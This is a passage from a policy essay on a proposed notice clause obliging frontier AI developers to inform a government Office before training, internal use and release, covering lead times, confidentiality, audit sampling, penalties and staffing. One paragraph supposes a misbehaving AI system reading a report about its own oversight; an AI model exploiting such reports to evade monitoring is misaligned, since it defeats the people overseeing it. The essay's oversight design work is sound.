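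The clause also covers the five cases, some better than others. Paragraph 1(a) applies to the big round of reinforcement learning and 1(d) to the new tools. The efficient base model and the model that never leaves the company fall under 1(b) or 1(c). The second firm becomes a covered developer only when a test shows that its model has reached a warning level. If the firm never tests its model, the Office may first learn of it by testing it after release. Requiring the original developer to report customers who seem to be collecting its model's outputs for distillation would narrow that gap.

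### Knowledge and lead time

For planned training, the clause follows Erben and colleagues, who mapped when a developer learns how much compute a model will take. The estimate is very uncertain when the developer plans its data centres, 3 to 12 months before training. The figure is exact once training ends, but notice at that point is useless for prevention. They recommend notice when the developer commits the chips, between a few days and two weeks before training starts.

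A fixed 14-day waiting period would be expensive at that stage. A developer that had to leave 10,000 chips idle for 14 days, at a rental price of $1.80 an hour each, would lose about $6 million. Paragraph 1(a) therefore requires notice when the developer commits the chips, but doesn't require the developer to wait.

Erben and colleagues also point out that later training can start with much less preparation, because the model's design already exists. For developers that train continuously, they suggest notice when a company commits to a programme that will pass the threshold within a defined period. The 60-day window in paragraph 1(b) applies the same idea to capability, so a developer can report a trend without having to predict the day a model will cross the threshold.

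Under the one-in-five standard, companies will sometimes send notices about models that never reach the level. If a company's estimates are well calibrated, up to four in five of the notices it sends at exactly that probability will be unnecessary. That is acceptable because each notice is a short document.

Requiring notice 14 days before internal use is a compromise. A 30-day period would put the deadline on day 20, when the latest test showed only 54 hours, and the notice would be largely guesswork. Release requires 30 days' notice because it exposes the public to the model and is harder to reverse, and because software makers may need the time to repair vulnerabilities.

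The three-day wait in paragraph 3 applies only to unexpected test results. If it also applied to late decisions, a company could shorten every 14-day period to three days by deciding at the last minute. A manager who decides on day 46 to give a reported model a payment card has to wait until day 60.

### What goes in, and what covers a family of checkpoints

A useful notice can fit on two or three pages. An official can learn a lot from one-line answers to several of the items that Charnock and colleagues would have developers disclose: whether a model runs without human steering for minutes or days, what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews, roughly how many employees have access, and where the model's abilities differ sharply from those of public models.

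*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* adds two good requirements. A company should include the strongest arguments against its own safety conclusions in the report and explain why it left anything out. Without that explanation, the reader can't tell a deliberate omission from something the company never checked. METR gave such an explanation in its assessment of GPT-5, stating that it skipped certain sabotage tests because the model's limited ability to act as an agent made them unnecessary.

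The same guide supports a single notice for similar checkpoints. It lets a company report on its riskiest model and explain why the argument extends to the others, and it doesn't require a new report for one added tool or a bug fix. Under paragraph 5, a company that produces a checkpoint every week would send one notice a year for a line of models instead of 52, plus an update when something important changes. The one-year limit comes from merger law, where a notice expires a year after the waiting period ends. The limit stops a developer from relying on a description that nobody has checked since the model was new.

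Paragraph 5 also deals with changed plans. Researchers pleased with the result on day 45 may want the model on day 46 instead of day 50. The developer has already notified the Office, so it only has to send the new date. If the correction had to wait for a quarterly report, officials might schedule a test for a week when the model was already in use.

### Keeping a notice secret

Merger law exempts filings from freedom of information requests and forbids the agencies to publish them except in legal proceedings, but it lets Congress see them. Paragraph 6 copies these rules and also allows filings to be shared with other agencies, because an office that learns of a new cyber capability can't do much unless it can tell the people who defend networks.

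Some details need more protection. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends a separate confidential annex on insider threats, because a description of who can access the weights and how the company monitors those people would help a dishonest employee. It also raises the possibility that a misbehaving AI system could read a report about itself. This is plausible because a company may well use that model to draft its own paperwork. The developer should keep the annex out of the model's training data and off systems the model can search.

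A developer might cite secrecy to leave out too much. Khan warns that broad exceptions for security and trade secrets can cover almost anything, and wants someone to rule on disputed redactions. The clause mostly avoids this problem by giving the Office the full text. If the Office later publishes summaries, a different official should decide what to remove.

Definitions are a more ordinary source of delay. Khan points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents affecting critical infrastructure, a reportable "critical" incident still has no settled definition. The first warning levels therefore belong in a schedule to the law. They will be imperfect, but companies can start using them at once.

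### How a breach would come to light

The FTC and DOJ find unreported mergers through the news, trade publications, and information from competitors, customers, suppliers and sometimes the companies themselves. In the 2025 fiscal year, they received 31 late corrective filings, compared with 2,006 reported transactions. These methods depend on outsiders noticing that a business has changed hands, but outsiders may not notice if a laboratory starts using a new model on day 50.

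California's law already has this weakness. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The clause should first require developers to keep, for perhaps five years, a unique fingerprint of each checkpoint, the date of every permission it received, its test results and the company's dated forecasts. If a manager calls the use on day 50 a "test", the permission log will still show that the checkpoint could change the company's code that day, a permission an isolated test doesn't need.

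An auditor can't read every entry but can check a random sample. If a company grants 1,000 permissions in a quarter and 20 of them belong to an unreported model, a random sample of 50 has about a 64% chance of including at least one of the 20 (1 − 0.95^20). If the model stays in use all year with similar numbers each quarter, four such samples have about a 98% chance. Sampling therefore works well for finding long internal use but poorly for finding a single weekend's work. It also works only if the log is complete and the auditor recognises a suspicious entry.

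Employees can fill some of those gaps because they know what people intended. A log may show that a test didn't happen, but an engineer may know that a director cancelled it to avoid a result. The law should protect contractors as well as staff, and protect anyone who reports a missing notice in good faith but is mistaken.

Erben and colleagues suggest using cloud companies' records to look for undeclared training on rented chips. A customer who held tens of thousands of linked chips for two months and filed no notice would warrant a phone call.

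Penalties have to suit the size of the companies. The merger penalty is up to $53,088 a day. If a developer missed the notice due on day 36 and the Office found out at release on day 140, the maximum for those 104 days would be about $5.5 million. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on research, that is roughly half of one percent of its research budget, which some might think worth paying for secrecy. A daily penalty set as a share of research spending would be harder to ignore.

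The FTC and DOJ's leniency is also worth copying. They generally don't seek penalties from a first-time offender who failed to file by mistake, corrects the mistake promptly and gives an acceptable explanation. They are less lenient about dishonesty. Amedisys, a home-health company, agreed to pay $1.1 million after the DOJ accused it of falsely certifying that it had answered a request for documents in full. The certification in paragraph 4 lets an AI regulator bring the same kind of case without having to prove what a model might have done.

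### What officials need in order to use a notice

Khan argues that OpenAI's proposed federal testing requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. A notice duty has a milder version of this weakness. Companies would have to send notices whether or not anyone was ready for them, but the notices would warn the government only if someone read them.

The Office therefore needs a staffed inbox and someone technical on call. In a 14-day period, it could acknowledge the notice on the first day, send questions by the third and test the model in the second week. For testing, it would need private test tasks and a secure way to use the model on the company's computers. It would also need named contacts at the agencies and software makers that might have to act. If the notice raised no concern, the Office could say so in writing, much as the merger agencies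 end a waiting period early.

In the worst case, officials may want to suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), which summarises the bill's July text, describes an emergency power that would let the Secretary of Commerce do this after finding in writing that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with the possibility of renewal. Notice on day 31 would give officials 19 days, before staff used the model, to gather evidence for such a finding or establish that none was needed.

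New offices rarely have staff time to spare. *The Frontier Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the duties that bill would give its new office, including defining key terms, setting up confidential reporting, reviewing every report, licensing outside auditors and collecting fees. The office would have to write all the required regulations and set up all the required mechanisms within 180 days. Such an office should start with the notices about capability and first internal use, and add the other notices once it has enough staff to read them.

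### Too many notices

Critics can fairly object that the setup trigger would swamp the Office with updates. A developer with 200 internal agents might make about 110 changes a year that are serious enough for a full evaluation. If each change led to an update, ten such developers would send 1,100 updates a year. The other triggers might add six per developer, for a total of 1,160.

The merger agencies handle more than that by reading most filings quickly. Of the 1,944 transactions in 2025 that were eligible for a second request, they opened an initial investigation into 9.7% and issued second requests in 2.1%. At the same rates, the Office would look into about 113 notices and examine 24 in depth. If each first reading takes four hours, each initial inquiry takes one person three weeks, and each in-depth examination takes one person six months, the Office would need about 22 technical staff,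 each working 1,800 hours a year.

That number is manageable, but it depends heavily on what share of notices need a deep inquiry. That share could be higher than it is for mergers, because merger agencies see many routine deals, while most AI notices would concern the strongest models in the country. If a fifth of the notices needed a deep inquiry, those inquiries alone would take about 116 people. The Office could then raise the warning levels, or accept a developer's plan for routine changes so that fewer of them need a separate update. It should avoid making the notices longer, because that would take up both developers' and the Office's time.

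Fees could pay for the staff. Merger filers pay a fee for each transaction, but charging AI developers for each notice would penalize them for reporting more. An annual levy on covered companies would raise the same money without that effect.

### Pressure to test less

A harder objection is that a duty triggered by test results makes testing less attractive. The clause removes most of the direct benefit of not testing. A developer that runs no tests during training must still notify the Office on day 36, because paragraph 1(c) applies to checkpoints it doesn't plan to test before use. Its deadline is five days later than that of the company that tested on day 30, but ten days earlier than that of the company that was surprised on day 45. It also breaks the law if it skips a test that the Office requires.

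A small firm outside the spending threshold has a stronger reason not to test, because a high score would bring it under the law. A much lighter first duty would help, perhaps just a one-page notice, with free use of the Office's tests, but some firms would still prefer not to know their score.

For large developers, the pressure comes mainly from what officials might do after receiving a notice. A company that expects every high score to lead to an order like the one that took Fable 5 off the market will choose easier tests, write cautious forecasts and consult its lawyers before its engineers. The law could provide that a truthful notice isn't evidence of wrongdoing and that officials need separate grounds for any order. That would reassure companies somewhat, but no government can promise to ignore a notice that describes a real danger.
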